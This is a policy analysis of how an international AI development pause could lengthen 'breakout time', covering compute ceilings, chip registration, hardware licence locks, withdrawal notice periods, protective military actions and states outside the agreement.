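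The attacks that did cause a delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, although an early attack is harder to justify to other countries. Osirak and the Syrian reactor were each the main facility in their country's programme, so Israel had only one site to destroy in each case. By 2025, Iran had several important sites and much more experienced engineers.

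## Treaty terms that lengthen breakout time

Treaty terms can lengthen breakout time by leaving a violator more work to do, slowing that work, or delaying its start. Other terms don't change breakout time but help the remaining parties notice a violation and respond sooner.

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before that month's US–China summit, starts from a target breakout time. It would set the permitted ceiling low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach the dangerous threshold. The proposal defines that threshold as AI that can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. Most drafts instead start with limits on chips or training, and the breakout time follows from those limits.

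The reasoning is that a harmless model can still be too useful for research to permit. Better models speed up research, so a violator would cover the last fifth of the distance faster than the fifth before it. The proposal treats one year as enough for slow institutions to react, and any additional time as a margin for error. The parties could still respond if a planned three years turned out to be one, but probably not if a planned one year turned out to be four months.

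The authority running the pause could also adjust the ceiling. If a leaked method made training 20% more efficient, the authority could order the deletion of the best permitted models and lower the ceiling by a generation. If someone released an open model above the ceiling, nobody could recall it, so the authority would cut the number of chips anyone may hold.

The author thought in September that full self-improvement was one to two years away. A freeze at the frontier would therefore start out short of the target, and the author's "gut instinct" was to destroy at least the weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But deletion can't set anyone back further than the best open model, which the author puts six to eight months behind the frontier. Adding that lag gives 18 to 32 months, so deletion would reach two years only on the longer forecasts and would fall short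 of three years on all of them.

Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the breakout time. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a violator with a tenth of the compute would take about three times as long. The AI Futures Project guesses it would take six times as long. Either effect is much larger than a six-month setback from deleting weights.

### Could anyone measure breakout time?

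Nobody can measure a breakout time without attempting a breakout. Inspectors can count chips, but they can only forecast how much research remains. The median dates for automated AI research that Scher and colleagues cited in late 2025 ran from 2028 to 2033, so the longest estimate of the time remaining was roughly three times the shortest. The September proposal's margin for error is also threefold, so disagreement about this one input could use up the whole margin. Even for Iran, where everyone agreed on the physics, specialists differed over whether breakout would take seven months or twelve.

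Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could test new models trained within the limits to see how much capability a given number of FLOP now produces. The tests would reveal some algorithmic progress, but only what developers put into declared models.

Someone would also need the power to lower the ceiling. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A government whose companies had just been told to delete their best model would have a strong reason to dispute the estimate.

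A target breakout time therefore seems more useful to negotiators than to inspectors. In the Iran deal, for example, negotiators used a one-year target to guide the talks, while the agreement itself limited centrifuges and uranium.

### Which routes the MIRI draft would slow

The draft sets no target breakout time, but most of its provisions act on one part of the clock.

| Provision | Route it mainly affects | Effect |
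|---|---|---|
| No new training above 10²⁴ FLOP | New model | Leaves more training to do |
| No post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Existing model | Leaves more training to do |
| Registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Covert project | Fewer hidden chips, earlier detection |
| Slow connections between chips | Open breakout | The violator must rewire first |
| Limits on annual chip production | Open breakout | Slower training |
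| Research restrictions | All routes | The compute needed falls more slowly |
| Protective actions | All routes | Less time to decide and act |

The post-training limit exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep running these models, and they try only to prevent large modifications. The limit may be too high to do that. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or between 5 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 10–20% utilisation. So the draft might have allowed R1's post-training, which used some of the least compute on record for a large gain. DeepSeek would still have needed permission, since American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10²² FLOP, and it could have used only techniques on an approved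 list. Cursor's work on Composer 2.5 would have exceeded the limit more than 300 times over.

Governments would have 120 days to find all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, register them and move them into declared sites. Scher and colleagues assume that a cluster of 16 H100s runs 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. It would then reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and the post-training limit in about ten weeks, so a violator could exceed that limit on chips nobody has to register. Memory makes this harder for the largest models. The draft limits an unregistered cluster to 1,280 GB, and a model with a trillion parameters fills about 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, before counting the additional data that training requires.

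Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does, at least with the methods of 2025. The technical body could require slow cables in declared data centres, so that a violator would have to install a faster network before it could train. This would probably take only weeks or months, because the chips, power and cooling would already be there.

The restrictions on research keep the other limits from becoming obsolete. If the compute needed for a given model falls by 3x a year, the largest cluster that inspectors can safely ignore shrinks at the same rate, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. They would restrict research on more efficient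 training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips, but not on applications such as drug discovery. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI unnoticed.

#### Faster answers and the use of force

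Some provisions shorten the response time instead. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Once the Executive Council called for a challenge inspection, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, whose work the draft explicitly protects.

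A government with credible evidence could also take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, without a prior vote. Outside emergencies, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first, and it would have to publish its aims and the conditions for stopping. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards. These rules could save weeks of argument about whether force is allowed, but a nuclear-armed state might still retaliate if its data centres were bombed.

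### Notice before leaving

A state can also leave an agreement legally, usually after giving notice. The periods vary a great deal:

| Agreement | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |
| MIRI's draft | 12 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months |
| START, the 1991 US–Soviet arms treaty | 6 months |
| Finke's recommendation for AI | 4 months |
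| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 3 months |

(Finke lists six months for the NPT, but Article X of the treaty says three.)

A twelve-month notice period would protect the remaining members from the state that leaves, whereas Finke's is meant to protect members that need to leave. He bases it on the fastest data-centre construction so far, so that members could withdraw in time to stay ahead of an outsider that already has the chips and is starting to build. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

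Finke's four-month period would be too long under a ceiling as low as the MIRI draft's. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days, and an outsider could probably fit them into an existing building. He acknowledges that the period would have to change if the smallest restricted project became easier to build.

The warning a notice period gives depends on what the leaving state can do before the period ends. Suppose a state needs 12 months to build a data centre and one month to train the forbidden model. If it starts building only after a year's notice has run out, the other states have 25 months from the announcement. If it builds during the notice period, they have 13. If it already has a suitable site, built for some permitted purpose, and breaks the agreement without giving notice, they have one month.

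A state can get around a notice period by preparing before it gives notice. Japan was already preparing to build the *Yamato* when it gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. North Korea used a different method. It suspended its 1993 withdrawal from the NPT one day before it took effect, then claimed in 2003 that it had only one day of notice left. A fixed expiry date creates a similar opening. Finke recommends a five-year agreement with a possible two-year extension, but notes that developers who expected it to lapse could spend the final period preparing.

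To deal with preparation, Scher and colleagues would require a leaving state to hand over its registered chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines during the 12 months, or make them permanently unusable, under supervision. By the earlier best-case estimate, a state with no chips or factories would need at least 33 months to make a new stock of chips, unless it had hidden some. Scher and colleagues would also require the council's consent for sales of chip-making equipment between members, because a country could otherwise join, build up an industry and leave.

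A treaty could require a state that withdraws to hand over its chips. A state that refused would reveal its intentions early, but it would still have the chips, and its breakout time would be no longer than its next training run. The requirement could be effective against a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its own AI industry because it had decided to leave the treaty.

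### Chips that need a rival's permission

Governments could give up some control over their chips before any of them wants to leave the treaty. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers adding a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. In one version, the chip needs a digitally signed licence to operate, which other parties can refuse to renew. In another, the chip blocks forbidden work, such as training above a certain size, and accepts new rules only if all or most of the parties sign them.

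With either lock in place, a government that wanted to break out would have to defeat the lock or make new chips without it. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country with its own chip industry could leave the treaty gradually by making unlocked chips, which would give the others a chance to react. By the earlier estimates, China would need between seven months and about two years to accumulate 500,000 unlocked H100-equivalents, whereas it could start training at once if there were no lock.

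The licences would have to be short. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit on new training. Even a one-day licence would allow 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still over the limit. Licences could stop a run as large as Grok 4's partway through, but a run slightly above the limit could finish before its licence expired. Short licences would also let a rival switch off a country's commercial AI services, even during a dispute unrelated to AI. Aarne and Petrie don't expect governments to use such a veto regularly, but they see it as leverage for a country that is falling behind.

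Scher and colleagues mention a harsher version, in which the United States and China install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips destroyed because of a false alarm couldn't be restored, whereas a licence could be renewed. In a crisis, each side might also want to press its switch first.

Neither government would trust a lock designed by the other, so Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each chip with two security processors, one from each side, and disabling the chip if their outputs disagree. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one device from a sabotaged batch of 1,000. Sampling at that rate would protect well against a large fraud but poorly against a small one.

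Chips secure enough to monitor remotely aren't ready, and the estimate Scher and colleagues consider most relevant is that developing them would take two to five years. Replacing the existing chips might then take four years, though they think engineers could retrofit the existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where those chips were.

#### If someone breaks the lock

A physical attack might unlock chips one at a time, but a software flaw could unlock a very large number at once. Breakout time would then fall back to the length of a training run, while everyone else's chips remained locked. The violator could also refuse to sign any change to the rules and so keep its rivals restricted. Its rivals would still know where its registered chips were and could bomb or sabotage them, but they might need some time to unlock their own.

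For this reason Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies what chips do would probably be more stable than one that locks them. A government that discovered a violation could resume its own work immediately, so the violator would gain less of a head start. Their example assumes that winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power and that whoever defects first wins 75% of the time. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, a 10% risk of catastrophe makes defecting worth about the same as staying:

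0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

If a secretly broken lock raised the chance of winning to 95%, the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 30% to have the same effect. They make an exception if a violator could win or cause a catastrophe within hours. A lock would then be safer, because no response could come in time.

### Data centres in third countries

Another option is to put the chips somewhere their owner can't easily seize them. Scher and colleagues briefly suggest that members could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. Iran's shipment of enriched uranium abroad in 2015 worked in a similar way.

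An owner whose chips are hosted in another country would have to build a new site and find new chips to violate the treaty at home, which takes months at best. But hosting doesn't prevent the owner from using copied weights, so if it needed only a little post-training, it could do that at home on a small number of chips. The owner could also bribe, threaten or invade the host.

The host itself might seize the site. A country that had never trained a frontier model would then have the chips to do so, although it might lack the staff and the methods. With 500,000 H100s, it could in principle repeat the Grok 4 run in 29 days. If the owners had divided the chips equally among ten hosts, any one host would need 290 days, which would give the others time to negotiate, cut off spare parts or attack. Licensed chips would help here too, since a host that seized them would still need permission to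 run them. Dividing the chips would, however, require inspectors to watch ten governments instead of one.

### States outside the agreement

These terms don't bind a country that never joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without restraining anyone else, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

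Treaty members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines to make them. They could still rent outsiders computing time at monitored data centres, and could stop if that proved too risky. Only members could own large clusters without facing a response, which gives countries a reason to join. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to follow if the two leading powers agree, and would allow Protective Actions against any that tried to build superintelligence. But an outsider hasn't accepted the rule it is accused of breaking, so an attack on it would be harder to justify and easier to mistake for ordinary aggression.

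Finke tests his recommendation on a less hopeful case, in which NATO and China sign but some countries with modest AI capabilities stay out. In that case, a low ceiling leaves a violator further from the dangerous threshold but also makes it easier for an outsider to catch up with the members.

Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but its international status is disputed. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a workable precedent. Although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, it accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

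### What it would cost, and whether governments would stay

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, companies and investors would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and researchers. They reply that people could keep using today's models, that the technical body could exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the sacrifice. They argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence.

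This argument is more convincing the more likely one thinks the catastrophe is. A government that put the risk at a tenth of a percent would be giving up large benefits for a very small reduction in risk. Less drastic plans, such as Plan A, would keep more of the benefits by continuing development under supervision, but they would leave a violator closer to the threshold.

Scher and colleagues also respond to critics who would rather dismantle the chip industry because it would take so long to rebuild. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough.

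Verification can show a government that its rival is complying, but it can't make the government want to stay in the agreement, as the American withdrawal from the Iran deal showed. The September proposal's author replies that the deal collapsed for political reasons largely unrelated to its breakout target, and that US relations with China are less hostile than US relations with Iran. The first point is true but doesn't answer the objection, because an AI agreement would also have to survive elections and changes of leadership.

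A long breakout time is most useful after political support for a treaty has gone. The Iran deal had secured a breakout time of a year, which gave both governments time to negotiate again after the American withdrawal, though they failed to. Locked chips could go further by holding a later government to rules its predecessor had accepted. But Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and may not sign one without a plausible way out. The terms that would lengthen breakout time most, such as surrendering chips on exit or giving a rival a veto over them, would also be the hardest for a government to accept.
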